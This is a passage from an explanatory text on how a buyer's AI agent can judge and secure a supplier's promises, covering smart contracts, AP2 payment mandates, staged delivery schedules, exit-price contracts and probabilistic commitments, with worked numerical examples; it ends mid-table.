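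A smart contract can replace the escrow holder with a program on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together. The program holds the 60 in digital money, and neither side can take it back except as the rules allow. But the program cannot examine the goods, so its code checks for something like a "pass" message signed with the laboratory's key. If the laboratory is careless, or the supplier has bribed it, the program pays for faulty goods, as its rules require. A supplier with worthless goods would gain up to 60 from a false pass, so it could offer a large part of that as a bribe.

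The program can't ship the goods itself, but by enforcing the payment it gives the supplier a reason to ship them. It also needs a rule for what happens if the laboratory never reports, or the money could stay locked up indefinitely. The buyer may want to delay the tests if the default is a refund, and the supplier may want to delay them if the default is payment.

### Commitment devices without a central operator

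Smart contracts are one example of what Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, call decentralised commitment devices. These use cryptography and many independent computers so that agents don't have to trust a single mediator. People have used such devices with large amounts of money at stake, and Sun and colleagues draw on that experience to warn designers of cooperative AI about several weaknesses:

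- **Front-running:** whoever decides the order of transactions can see them in advance and insert its own first. It might see the buyer's order for scarce capacity, buy the capacity itself and resell it at a higher price.
- **Collusion:** a mediator may take a bribe to misreport what an agent has committed to, and no single agent may be able to prove it.
- **Denial of service:** an attacker can stop a message from reaching the device. If the supplier promised to ship only if the buyer paid by Friday, blocking the payment until Saturday would free it from the promise.
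- **False inputs:** the device may work perfectly on information that does not match the world, as with the bribed laboratory.

Users also need to know that the device itself has run correctly. They can require a mathematical proof of each computation, or rely on others to watch for cheating and impose penalties. In 2023, proofs made even small neural networks 10 to 20 times slower, and most working systems relied on penalties. Penalties fail when someone can gain more from cheating once than they stand to lose. Sun and colleagues cite a $20 million loss that happened this way.

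### Signed mandates in agent payments

Payment companies have the narrower problem of confirming that a person authorised what an agent is buying. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported that more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported the launch of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). The protocol uses mandates, which are signed records designed to reveal tampering. In AP2's original form, an "intent mandate" recorded the conditions under which an agent could buy something while its user was away, and separate mandates covered the final basket and the payment.

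AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has two linked mandates instead. A checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying, and a payment mandate covers the payment. Each has a matching receipt, and the parties can use the mandates as evidence in a dispute. The documentation for a related standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP, 2026), explains that the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds. The checkout mandate must include the terms the business has signed, so the buyer's platform signs both the terms and the business's signature. Neither side can then easily claim to have agreed to something else.

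Each mandate can be open or closed. Eco, a payments vendor, describes how version 0.2 handles purchases when the user is away. The user signs an open mandate that sets limits and names the agent's key. This mandate might, for example, let the buyer's agent spend up to 60 on certain goods before Friday. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase, and the companies involved check the closed mandate against every limit.

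Mandates therefore help guard against agents that exceed their authority. A supplier can check that the buyer's owner has authorised the payment, and the buyer gets signed terms from the business as well as a message from its agent. But both mandates cover only what the parties agreed to and who may pay. If the signed terms read "ships once tests pass", the signatures prove that the supplier accepted those words, but a laboratory must still confirm whether the tests have passed. A mandate is not escrow either, because AP2 does not move the money itself.

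### Noticing that a promiser has given up

Between payment and the shipping date, the buyer may want to know whether the supplier is still working on the order. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) presents a method for inferring this from the promiser's actions. The observer's program is given the promised result and the available actions. After each action, it estimates whether the promiser has moved closer to the result. It also uses landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in any successful plan. For instance, a box that has to travel by plane must at some point be on the plane.

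The recipient sets a tolerance for wasted steps, since a promiser may have other work to do. If the share of wasted steps exceeds the tolerance, the program classifies the commitment as abandoned. It does so immediately if the promiser's action makes the result impossible, as when a supplier sells the only stock that would have met the order.

In one example, a plane that has promised to deliver two boxes wastes two of its nine steps on a detour. The tolerance is 30%, or 2.7 steps, so the plane still counts as committed. In another, a truck carrying a box wastes two steps before turning towards its destination. Its recipient tolerates no waste, so the program reports that the truck has abandoned its commitment, even though it is now heading the right way. The program's verdict can therefore reflect the recipient's tolerance as much as the promiser's intentions.

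Pereira and colleagues report that the method detected abandonment in nearly all cases, but they tested it on only 30 problems. The tolerance helped determine which cases counted as abandonment, so the result mainly shows that the method is good at detecting wasted steps. The method also assumes that the observer sees every action, but a buyer sees very little of what happens inside a supplier's factory.

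The buyer can still look for the landmarks, the steps that must happen before a tested order can ship. Samples must reach the laboratory and someone must arrange transport, and outsiders can confirm both. If the samples have not arrived a week before the test deadline, the supplier may have given up or may just be late. It has not yet broken its promise to ship, so the buyer should ask what has happened before recording a violation.

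## Splitting a promise into steps

A buyer's agent that pays the whole 60 in advance puts all of it at risk, however carefully it checks on the supplier. It can risk less by paying in instalments and waiting to receive part of the goods after each one.

Schelling recommended dividing agreements into steps in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose two people each promise to give a large sum to charity if the other does. Whoever gives first has to trust the other to follow. If they take turns making small donations instead, neither risks more than one small donation at a time. Each also has a reason to make the next donation, because if one stopped, the other would too.

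The supplier's deal can work the same way. If the goods come in two halves, each worth 50 to the buyer and costing the supplier 20, the buyer can pay 30 before each half. If the supplier keeps the first payment and delivers nothing, the buyer loses 30 instead of 60, and the supplier gives up the second payment.

### Why a known last step causes trouble

The second half has the same problem as the original deal, on a smaller scale. The supplier would keep the second 30 and deliver nothing, so the buyer won't make the second payment. Without a second payment to expect, the supplier would keep the first and deliver nothing, so the buyer won't make the first payment either.

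Splitting a promise into more steps doesn't help by itself. With a thousand deliveries, a selfish supplier would still keep the last payment without delivering, so the buyer would not make it. The 999th delivery would then be the last and would fail for the same reason, and so on back to the first (backward induction).

The argument needs a last step that both sides can identify. Suppose that all deliveries are the same size, the supplier earns half its cost on each, and after each one there is a probability *d* that the buyer will want another. A supplier that delivers at a cost of *c* can then expect later profits of

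0.5*c* × (*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + ...) = 0.5*c* × *d*/(1 − *d*).

This is at least *c* if *d* is two thirds or more. A supplier that usually expects another order therefore has a reason to deliver this one, even though the orders will eventually stop.

A single order has a known end, so the supplier needs some other reason to make the last delivery. The prospect of a good rating or the buyer's next order can be enough, even if it is worth little to the supplier.

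### Six deliveries instead of one

Suppose the supplier gets a later benefit worth 2 only if it finishes the order honestly. The buyer pays before each delivery, and each payment is 1.5 times the supplier's cost for that delivery, so the payments still total 60 and the costs 40.

After each payment, the supplier compares the cost of delivering with what it would lose by stopping. If the delivery costs *c* and all the later deliveries together cost *R*, delivering is at least as good as stopping when

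*c* ≤ *R*/2 + 2.

*R*/2 is the profit still to come, and 2 is the value of finishing. The buyer can work out the largest safe deliveries by starting at the end:

- The last delivery can cost at most 2, because no profit comes after it.
- The one before can cost at most 2/2 + 2 = 3.
- The one before that can cost at most (2 + 3)/2 + 2 = 4.5.
- The three before those can cost at most 6.75, 10.125 and about 15.19.

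The six limits add up to about 41.6, enough to cover the supplier's cost of 40. The last five add up to only about 26.4, so five deliveries would be too few.

If every delivery were exactly at its limit, the supplier would do equally well by delivering or stopping, and the plan would work only if it delivered whenever it was indifferent. The buyer doesn't have to assume this, because the limits leave about 1.6 to spare. In the following plan, delivering is always strictly better:

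| Delivery | Buyer pays first | Delivery costs the supplier | Supplier loses by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.21 | 14.14 | 14.93 |
| 2 | 14.85 | 9.90 | 9.98 |
| 3 | 9.90 | 6.60 | 6.68 |
| 4 | 6.66 | 4.44 | 4.46 |
| 5 | 4.44 | 2.96 | 2.98 |
| 6 | 2.94 | 1.96 | 2.00 |

If each part of the goods is useful by itself and worth two and a half times its cost, the buyer can lose at most the first payment of 21.21. When it makes the second payment, it already has goods worth 35.35.

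This payment rule needs at least six deliveries, and the six cannot be equal. Each would then cost 6.67, far more than the supplier would give up by skipping the last one. More deliveries would lower the buyer's exposure further. Equal deliveries could cost at most 2 each, so the supplier would have to make 20 of them, and the buyer would risk only 3 at the start. Whether 20 deliveries are better than six depends on what each extra delivery costs to send and inspect.

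If finishing is worth nothing to the supplier, the last delivery can cost at most 0. The one before it can then cost at most 0/2 + 0 = 0, and the same is true of every earlier delivery, however many there are. But if finishing is worth even 0.1, 14 deliveries are enough to cover the whole order.

The buyer should use a low estimate of the final value. If finishing is worth only 1, the supplier in the table would not make the last delivery, and the plan would unravel if both parties knew this. A plan based on a final value of 1 needs eight deliveries and would also work if the true value were 2. The buyer can also give the supplier a reason to finish, for instance by putting the last payment in escrow.

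### Finding a safe order

In the six-delivery plan, each payment is a fixed multiple of the next delivery's cost. *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1995) studies a more general problem, in which two software agents exchange goods and money and nobody enforces the deal. The agents may be able to choose the order of the goods and the size of each payment so that neither ever gains by leaving.

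Despotovic and Aberer, in *Trust-Aware Delivery of Composite Goods*, set out Sandholm's conditions for such an exchange. At every point, the total the buyer has paid must lie between two limits:

- **Lower limit:** the value of the goods delivered so far, minus the buyer's gain from the whole deal. If the buyer has paid less than this, it does better by leaving with the goods.
- **Upper limit:** the cost of the goods delivered so far, plus the supplier's gain from the whole deal. If the buyer has paid more than this, the supplier does better by leaving with the money.

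A delivery raises both limits but doesn't change the total paid, so the total must be below the upper limit before the delivery and above the lower limit after it. An order of deliveries is safe if, for each delivery, some total meets both requirements.

In the supplier's deal, the buyer gains 40 and the supplier gains 20, or 22 if finishing is worth an extra 2. Four deliveries are then enough:

| Delivery | Worth to the buyer | Cost to the supplier | Least the buyer must have paid | Most it can have paid |
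|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 24.4 | 21 | 22 |
| 2 | 25 | 10 | 46 | 46.4 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 56 | 56.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 60 | 60.4 |

The buyer could bring its total payments to 21.5, 46.2, 56.2 and then 60. The first payment is about the same as in the six-delivery plan, but this plan needs two fewer deliveries because the supplier now takes some risk too. After the first delivery, the supplier has spent 24.4 and received 21.5. It can accept the 2.9 shortfall because the buyer wants the remaining goods and has to pay for them.

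The last delivery is again the weak point. If finishing has no extra value, the buyer can have paid at most 60 minus the cost of the last item before that item is delivered, yet must have paid the full 60 afterwards. Both conditions can hold only if the last item costs the supplier nothing to hand over. Despotovic and Aberer call this result "rather negative for isolated exchanges".

A supplier loses almost nothing by handing over some items. If the goods are a machine that needs an activation code, the supplier can deliver the machine, wait for the rest of the money and then send the code. It gains nothing by withholding the code, although the buyer still has to assume that an indifferent supplier will send it. *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design* also finds that whether safe exchange is possible depends partly on whether the parties have, or can create, special items to exchange.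 Other factors include escrow fees and what a party would lose by defecting.

The order of delivery matters when some goods are expensive to make and others are mainly valuable to the buyer. Despotovic and Aberer's method puts items that cost the supplier more than they are worth to the buyer early in the order, because these move the two limits apart. It then fills the remaining places from last to first. For the last place, it picks the item with the largest gain from trade among those cheap enough to be safe there, which gives both sides something to look forward to during the earlier steps.

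Sometimes no order of delivery is safe. Suppose the goods are a machine that costs 38 and is worth 95, and spare parts that cost 2 and are worth 5. If the machine comes first, the buyer has a reason to stay only if it has already paid at least 55, but the supplier will leave if it has received more than 22. If the machine comes last, the supplier saves 38 by not delivering it and gives up only the final value of 2. The parties would have to find a way to divide the machine. Money can also come in units that are too large. Chung's *Smaller Exchanges, Larger Regimes*, a study of treaties, gives the example of two parties who want to share $300 equally but have only $100 bills.

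Despotovic and Aberer's own contribution is to let a party take an unsafe step if it trusts the other enough. Suppose finishing has no extra value, the goods come in two halves, and the buyer thinks there is a 90% chance that the supplier will deliver even when it would gain by stopping. The buyer can safely pay 20 for the first half. It then pays the other 40 on trust. If the supplier keeps that payment, the buyer has paid 60 for goods worth 50, so it loses 10. Its average gain is

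0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 10 = 35,

compared with 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 60 = 30 if it pays everything in advance. Its reliance threshold falls from 0.6 to 10/50, or 0.2, because it needs trust for only one of the two halves.

All these calculations assume that each side knows what every item costs the supplier and what it is worth to the buyer. A supplier has a reason to hide its costs, since knowing them would help the buyer bargain. The simplest method also assumes that the value of one item doesn't depend on the others. When it does, finding a safe order for a long list can take too much computing to be practical.

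### Starting small with an unfamiliar supplier

The six-delivery plan begins with the largest delivery, but cautious buyers usually begin with a small order because they don't know what kind of supplier they are dealing with.

*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models long-term partners who are unsure of each other's motives and decide together how much is at stake. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) presents a version in which only one side's motives are hidden. In each period, one player chooses the stakes, and the other then cooperates or betrays. Cooperation benefits both players in proportion to the stakes, and the relationship continues. Betrayal gives the betrayer a single larger gain, harms the other player and ends the relationship.

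Suppose a buyer places an order of size *s* every month, and an honest delivery earns the supplier *s*. The supplier values next month's profit at 90% of this month's, so staying honest forever is worth *s*/(1 − 0.9) = 10*s*. If cheating would earn it only 5*s*, perhaps because it would lose other customers, it stays honest. If cheating would earn it 20*s*, it will cheat sooner or later, and the buyer would prefer that it happen while orders are small.

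The buyer can't simply place one tiny order and then a huge one. If next month's order will be of size *t*, a dishonest supplier can cheat now for 20*s*, or deliver now and cheat next month for *s* + 0.9 × 20*t*. It has no reason to wait as long as

20*s* ≥ *s* + 18*t*, which gives *t* ≤ 1.056*s*.

If orders grow by more than about 5.6% a month, a dishonest supplier gains more by waiting to cheat until they are larger. At that rate, orders take about 43 months to grow tenfold. Hua and Watson describe this as a trade-off between how fast the stakes rise and when a bad partner reveals itself.

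*Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 2002) finds that good partners can establish cooperation by starting small, however pessimistic they are about each other at first. In the best equilibria, good and bad partners also separate quickly, but this depends on keeping to the original plan. A buyer that has seen several honest deliveries will be tempted to increase its orders faster, and a dishonest supplier that expects this will wait to cheat until they grow. When Watson required plans that would hold up against such revisions, the partners separated more slowly.

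Starting small also protects against suppliers that cheat and then come back under another name. Hua and Watson describe a model by Ghosh and Ray in which people can leave a partner at any time and find a new one who knows nothing about their past. If every new relationship begins with low stakes, a cheat has to repeat that unprofitable stage with each new partner. This is useful against software agents because their owners can easily replace them.

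The two arguments deal with different risks, so they don't conflict. In the six-delivery plan, the buyer knows the supplier's motives and both know when the order will end. The supplier is most tempted to cheat when little future profit remains, so the last deliveries have to be small. In Watson's models, the relationship can continue indefinitely, so there is no known last step. The first orders have to be small because the buyer knows least about the supplier's motives at the beginning.

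A new supplier with a single order presents both risks, so the buyer may want small deliveries at the start and the end. The buyer could add a trial delivery to the six-delivery plan, paying 3 for goods that cost the supplier 2 and reducing the next delivery to match. But the payment after the trial would be 18.21, and even a supplier that planned to take that payment and deliver nothing more would spend 2 to get it. The buyer would therefore learn little about the supplier's honesty from the trial.

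A small trial order would be a better test of a supplier's ability than of its honesty, since a dishonest supplier can wait for a larger order before cheating, but waiting doesn't help an incompetent one pass. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, studied buyers who use a trial order to find out whether a firm in a developing country can carry out a large project. They link the decision to start small to the risk involved and the cost of finding another partner. A trial of ability has to resemble the real job, because ten good units made by hand would not show that a factory can make 500.

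Buying in pieces can also hurt the buyer. *Bargaining over a Divisible Good in the Market for Lemons* (Gerardi, Maestri and Monzón) models a seller who knows the quality of the goods and a buyer who doesn't. The buyer makes offers over time and is tempted to split its purchases of the high-quality good, so its present offers compete with its future ones. The buyer's gain falls to zero as delays become negligible and the goods can be divided more finely. A buyer's agent that splits an order to reduce its exposure should therefore agree the price of every instalment at the start.

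### Experiments with gradual trust

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) proposed that small first stakes give people a low-risk way to show that they are willing to cooperate and to find out whether others are. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2019), in *Starting Small*, tested the idea in a prisoner's dilemma that each pair played twice. They assumed that some people, but not all, will cooperate if they think the other player is likely enough to do the same. In some conditions the experimenters divided the stakes between the two rounds, and in others the players did.

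The best division puts more at stake in the second round, but not too much more. If nearly everything depends on the second round, a selfish player will cooperate in the first to be trusted in the second, so the first round reveals nothing. Players who could choose the division tended to start small, and they gained more than players who were assigned the same stakes. This partly supports negotiating the steps instead of accepting a standard schedule. However, two rounds are too few to show how people handle a long series of rising stakes.

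Kartal, Müller and Tremewan studied a longer partnership game with no fixed last round and varied which levels of trust the players could choose. As Hua and Watson summarise the results, players who knew very little about their partners could build trust if they were able to start small and raise the stakes gradually, and they used that option. Ye and colleagues (2020) found a similar result for groups in a weakest-link game, where the lowest effort determines everyone's reward. The experimenters set the stakes in advance, and groups whose stakes rose cooperated more.

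Other experiments raise doubts about why gradual approaches work. Marx and Matthews showed in 2000 that a group can fund a project over several rounds that it couldn't fund in one, if completing it brings an extra benefit. Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007) tested this by comparing groups that contributed in a single round with groups that could contribute over several. People gave more over several rounds, as Schelling had suggested. But the increase didn't depend on the extra benefit, or on whether players could respond to what others in their group had given.

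If people give more in stages even when they can't respond to one another, the incentives described above can't fully explain their behavior. A software agent that calculates its own interest at every step may not behave as people do. A buyer's agent dealing with such an agent should make sure that each step is in the other agent's interest, and should not rely on any cooperation beyond that.

### Parts that are useless until the end

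The buyer's exposure fell to 21.21 in the six-delivery plan because each part of the goods was useful by itself. Some goods, such as a bridge or a program that won't run without its last component, are useless until complete. For these goods, the buyer's exposure grows with every payment. After the fifth delivery the buyer has paid 57.06 and has nothing usable, and the last payment brings its exposure to the full 60.

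The supplier's incentives haven't changed, so it will still finish if it can. But staging no longer protects the buyer if the supplier goes bankrupt or finds the last component too difficult. The buyer can reduce that risk by asking for the hardest part first, while it has paid little. It could also ask for drawings and source code at each stage, so that another firm could finish the job.

Parts that are useless on their own allow a different order of payment. A buyer has no reason to walk away with an unfinished bridge. By Sandholm's test, the supplier could build everything except a last component that costs less than 2, receive the full 60, and still prefer to finish. The buyer would risk nothing until it could see that the work was nearly complete.

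### New demands after the buyer has invested

That arrangement is safe only if both sides keep to the agreed price. Once the supplier has spent more than 38 on a bridge that nobody else wants, the buyer could offer 10 for all of it, and the supplier would lose less by accepting than by refusing.

In the original deal, the supplier could also hold up the buyer by demanding another 50 on delivery. Splitting the order into six deliveries doesn't prevent this if the goods are useless until complete. After paying 57.06 for the first five, the buyer would still give in to a demand for 50 instead of the agreed 2.94 for the last, and would lose 7.06 overall.

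If the parts are useful separately, the supplier has much less power to raise the price. The last delivery is worth only 4.90 to the buyer, so the supplier can add at most 1.96 to the agreed price before the buyer prefers to do without it. Separately useful parts protect a buyer from hold-up as well as from default. A buyer that can't get such parts can look for a second supplier able to finish the work, or avoid spending money on things that are useful only with this supplier's goods.

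The parties can also fix the terms before either depends on the other. An option contract gives the buyer the right, but not the duty, to buy later at a set price. A requirements contract commits the buyer to one seller for whatever quantity it turns out to need. The economist Eric Rasmusen compares these contracts as responses to hold-up and finds that both avoid forcing the parties to complete a deal that no longer makes sense when an ordinary contract would be too costly to get out of. A requirements contract also evens out the seller's profits between good and bad times, which allows a price closer to the cost of production.

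### A promise with an exit price

A supplier may want the freedom to leave a deal. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, propose contracts that either party can end at any time, for any reason, by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. The supplier could instead list every event that would excuse it, but Sandholm and Lesser point out three problems with such lists. The parties can't foresee every event, the number of possible combinations of events soon becomes unmanageable, and if only one party can observe an event, it may lie about it.

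Suppose the buyer will pay 60 on delivery, the supplier's cost is 40, and the supplier can leave by paying the buyer 45. There is a 20% chance that another customer will offer the supplier 150 for the same capacity. If that happens, the supplier leaves and earns 150 − 40 − 45 = 65 instead of 20, while the buyer gets 45 instead of its usual gain of 40. On average, the supplier earns 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 65 = 29 and the buyer earns 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 45 = 41, so both do better than under a contract that neither could leave.

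A lower exit price would favour the supplier. At 15, the supplier would leave for any offer above 75, and if it left, the buyer would get 15 instead of 40. If the chance of such an offer is 30%, the contract is worth 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 15 = 32.5 to the buyer. The buyer's agent should therefore read the promise as "I will ship or pay you 15, whichever suits me", and ask for a lower price for the goods in return. The agent should also record the promise in that form in its ledger, because a supplier that pays the 15 has kept to the contract.

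The exit penalty must account for any money the buyer has already paid. If the buyer pays 60 in advance and the supplier can leave by paying 15 without returning the 60, the supplier earns 45 by leaving and only 20 by shipping, so it would leave even if no other customer appeared. In a staged deal, the penalty should also cover what the buyer has spent in reliance on later steps. Sandholm and Lesser note that a penalty can rise over time, which would suit a buyer that depends more on the supplier as the work goes on.

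Exit prices also affect how carefully an agent makes promises. Sandholm and Lesser see an advantage in letting an agent bid based on a rough calculation, without checking that it can meet all its obligations, and offer the same capacity to several customers at once. The agent can then back out of the deals it doesn't want. This saves the agent time, but a buyer that receives a promise with a low exit price should suspect that the supplier hasn't yet checked whether it can deliver.

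A supplier's silence does not show that it still wants the deal. If both sides want to leave and the first to do so must pay the other an exit price of 15, each has a reason to wait. They may end up carrying out a contract that neither wants. Sandholm and Lesser show that exit prices can still raise both sides' expected gains and make possible some deals that neither side would accept if it could not leave. A buyer's agent that needs the goods by a certain date should ask for an exit price high enough to pay for a replacement at short notice.

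## How far to rely on a promise that may be broken

Instalments and exit prices limit what the buyer can lose, but its agent still has to decide whether the supplier is likely enough to deliver. In the original deal, where the buyer pays 60 in advance for goods worth 100, the chance of delivery has to exceed 0.6.

### Combining the chances

The supplier promised to ship once tests pass. For the goods to arrive, the tests must pass, the supplier must be able to ship, and it must want to. The buyer's agent can always multiply these three probabilities if it estimates each on the assumption that the earlier ones went well:

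P(pass) × P(able, given a pass) × P(willing, given a pass and ability)

If the supplier's agent has made what Tang and colleagues call an empty commitment, the second factor is zero and the agent's goodwill doesn't matter. For the third factor, the buyer needs evidence about this supplier and this kind of deal, because how often language models broke their announcements varied so much from game to game.

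The agent can ignore the words after "given" only if the factors are independent, meaning that learning about one reveals nothing about the others. A common cause can make them dependent. Suppose the tests are certain to pass, and the supplier is equally likely to be financially sound or nearly bankrupt. A sound supplier is able to ship 95% of the time and, if able, willing 95% of the time. For a nearly bankrupt one, both figures are 55%. Ability and willingness each average 0.75, and multiplying the averages gives 0.56. The correct figure is

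0.5 × 0.95² + 0.5 × 0.55² ≈ 0.60,

because the suppliers that can't ship are often the same ones that don't want to.

Dependence can also make a promise look better than it is. Suppose the goods pass 75% of the time and the supplier is always able to ship. Other customers want goods that pass, so the supplier is willing to ship those to the buyer only 75% of the time. Nobody else wants goods that fail, so it would always be willing to ship those. Its overall willingness is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 1 ≈ 0.81. Multiplying that by the chance of a pass gives 0.61, just over the threshold. But the buyer gets the goods only if they pass and the supplier then ships them, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56.

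A shared cause of failure is especially dangerous when the buyer relies on a second supplier as a backup. If each supplier fails 20% of the time independently, both fail 4% of the time. But suppose half of each supplier's failures come from strikes at a port they both use. Strikes then stop both suppliers 10% of the time, and both fail about 11% of the time in total.

Keeping the probability of each step separate also matters because some failures can cost more than others. Suppose a buyer pays 60 in advance for goods worth 100. The tests pass 70% of the time, and the supplier ships 80% of the time after a pass, so the chance of delivery is 0.56. If every failure costs the buyer the whole 60, paying loses 4 on average. If the supplier also promises a refund after failed tests and keeps that promise 80% of the time, the buyer gets back 0.3 × 0.8 × 60 = 14.4 on average. Paying then gains 10.4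 on average, although the goods are no more likely to arrive.

### What a good record is worth

Suppose the supplier agrees to do three small things before the buyer pays: send a specification, answer questions by a deadline and provide a sample. The last step is to ship the goods after payment. The buyer can learn about the supplier's willingness to keep that promise from how it carries out the earlier steps.

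The buyer thinks the supplier is equally likely to be reliable or an opportunist. A reliable supplier keeps each step with probability 0.95. An opportunist keeps each early step with probability 0.8 to win the buyer's trust, but always breaks the last step, which is shipment. Before seeing any steps, the buyer therefore puts the chance of shipment at 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.48.

If the supplier keeps all three early steps, the buyer can update this figure with Bayes' rule, which compares how well each type explains the evidence:

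1. A reliable supplier would keep all three with probability 0.95³ ≈ 0.857.
2. An opportunist would do so with probability 0.8³ = 0.512.
3. The two types were equally likely at first, so the supplier is now reliable with probability 0.857/(0.857 + 0.512) ≈ 0.63.
4. A reliable supplier ships with probability 0.95 and an opportunist never does, so the chance of shipment is about 0.59.

This is still just below the threshold of 0.6, despite the supplier's perfect record. The result depends heavily on how an opportunist would have behaved during the early steps:

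| Chance that an opportunist keeps each early step | Chance that the supplier is reliable, after three kept steps | Chance that it ships |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Completing inexpensive early steps is weak evidence that a supplier will complete an expensive final one, because an opportunist would complete the early steps too. In the last row, the good record even counts slightly against the supplier, because reliable suppliers sometimes miss a step by accident and this opportunist never does.

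A buyer deciding how far to rely on a supplier's promise should ask what an opportunist would have gained by skipping each step the supplier has taken. Sending a specification costs almost nothing, but a supplier that turns away another customer to keep capacity free gives up real profit, so an opportunist would do that less often.

A missed step is stronger evidence than a kept one. If a reliable supplier keeps early steps 95% of the time and an opportunist keeps them 80% of the time, each kept step multiplies the odds that the supplier is reliable by 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19. A missed step multiplies them by 0.05/0.2, or 0.25, and it would take more than eight kept steps to offset that. The two-type model exaggerates this difference because it leaves out honest suppliers that are often late.

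The chance that a supplier ships also depends on how common reliable suppliers are. If 80% of the suppliers on a marketplace are reliable, the chance of shipment is 0.76 before the supplier has done anything and about 0.83 after it completes three promised steps. Finding out who is allowed to sell there may be more useful than watching a supplier complete small steps.

These calculations also treat every step as either kept or broken. *Promises Kept, Promises Broken* proposes a finer measure of how well an agent has met its past commitments, one that accounts for time and agents' own preferences. If a delivery arrives a day late, the promise could then count as nearly kept for a buyer restocking a warehouse but as broken for a caterer.

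### Promises that come with a probability

A supplier that depends on machines, weather or other firms can't honestly guarantee a result, but it may be able to say how likely the result is. It can then make a probabilistic commitment, which is a promise to act so that a stated fact will hold by time *T* with probability at least *p*. For example, the supplier might say, "The goods will be in your warehouse by day 10, with probability at least 0.8." Xuan and Lesser studied such commitments in 1999, and in 2007 Witwicki and Durfee published the first algorithm for finding good ones.

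The promiser could instead list every condition on which delivery depends. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2023), in *Risk-aware analysis for interpretations of probabilistic achievement and maintenance commitments*, point out that the recipient usually couldn't observe those conditions or predict how likely they were. A single probability is easier to use. (This is Satinder Singh, who is unrelated to Munindar Singh.)

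In this model, the recipient plans with a Markov decision process, which consists of the situations it could be in, the actions it could take, the chance that each action leads to each new situation, and the rewards. Each situation includes some things that the recipient controls and one fact that only the promiser controls, such as whether the goods have arrived. To plan, the recipient needs the chance that this fact holds at each time, but the promise covers only time *T*.

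The gap gives the promiser freedom to change its plans. Zhang and colleagues describe a rover that promises to leave an area by a set time with a set probability. Before then, it has to collect valuable rocks, but it doesn't know in advance which ones are valuable, so it can't say at the start exactly when it will leave. As it learns more, it can change its route and departure time, as long as it still keeps its promise.

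The recipient has to fill the gap with an assumption, usually a single branch at time *T*, where the fact becomes true with probability *p* and otherwise never does. A buyer's agent that assumed this would plan for delivery on day 10 or not at all, and ignore the chance of an early delivery.

Zhang and colleagues use the example of a robot in a corridor to show how relying on a promise can go wrong. The corridor has ten squares, numbered 0 to 9. The robot starts on square 3 and is penalized 1 point for every step until it reaches either end. A closed gate blocks the way to square 0, and another agent has promised to open it by time 6.

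- If the robot uses the single-branch assumption, it expects to reach square 0 at time 7. It can reach square 9 at time 6, so it walks right.
- The gate actually opens at time 2. By then the robot is on square 5, and square 9 is closer than square 0, so it keeps going and pays 6 in all.
- Had it known when the gate would open, it would have walked left and paid 3.

The robot loses 3 by guessing wrongly, which is the most it can lose. The researchers prove that a recipient using the single branch never loses more than the difference between having the gate open throughout and closed throughout, which is 6 − 3 = 3 here. An early opening can't hurt the robot, since it can carry on as if the gate were still closed. The proof assumes that the gate changes at most once, that the robot never prefers it closed, and that the promiser does no more than it promised.

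The guarantee concerns the average result of the whole plan, so a recipient should still revise its estimate while it waits. Suppose the buyer learns that the total chance of delivery is 0.8, spread evenly over the ten days. If nothing has come by the end of day 8, the chance that delivery will still happen is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.20), or about 0.44. A buyer that kept to the single branch would still be using 0.8 when it decided whether to hire fitters for day 10.

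### Promises to keep things as they are

An achievement commitment is a promise to make something true, such as a promise to ship. An agent can also promise to keep something true, for example by holding capacity for a buyer that already has a reservation, and this is called a maintenance commitment. *Maintenance commitments*, by Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, added this second kind to Munindar Singh's framework. Maintenance commitments can describe situations that an achievement commitment with a time condition cannot.

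Earlier researchers found it much harder to coordinate agents around promises to maintain a condition than around promises to achieve one, though the two look like mirror images. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Modeling Probabilistic Commitments for Maintenance Is Inherently Harder than for Achievement*, traced the difficulty to the recipient, whereas the earlier researchers had assumed that maintenance promises were harder to keep. The promiser does almost the same calculation in both cases, but only a promise of achievement gives the recipient a safe way to fill in the times it leaves unspecified.

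The corridor shows why. This time the gate starts open, and the promiser undertakes to keep it open until time 4 with a probability barely above zero. The cautious assumption would seem to be that the gate will close at once if it is going to close early:

1. The robot expects the gate to close immediately, so it takes a step right, to square 4.
2. The gate is still open. On the robot's assumption, this means that the gate will stay open through time 4, so the robot turns back.
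3. At time 4 the robot is on square 1, and the gate closes in front of it.
4. It sets off for the other end and runs out of time, having paid 10.

Ignoring the gate would have carried a penalty of 6, and walking straight to square 0 a penalty of 3. The robot has lost 7, more than the limit of 3 that applied to the promise of achievement. The worst time for the gate to close was just before the robot needed it, rather than immediately.

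The example relies on an almost worthless promise, but the 2023 study also tested less contrived cases. It created 2,500 random pairs of promisers and recipients in each of four settings. It chose the promise in one of three ways, as the best for the promiser, the recipient or both together. The table gives the range of average losses across the twelve combinations of setting and choice, as a percentage of the difference between a gate that is always open and one that is always closed.

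| Recipient's assumption about the missing times | Promise to achieve | Promise to maintain |
|---|---|---|
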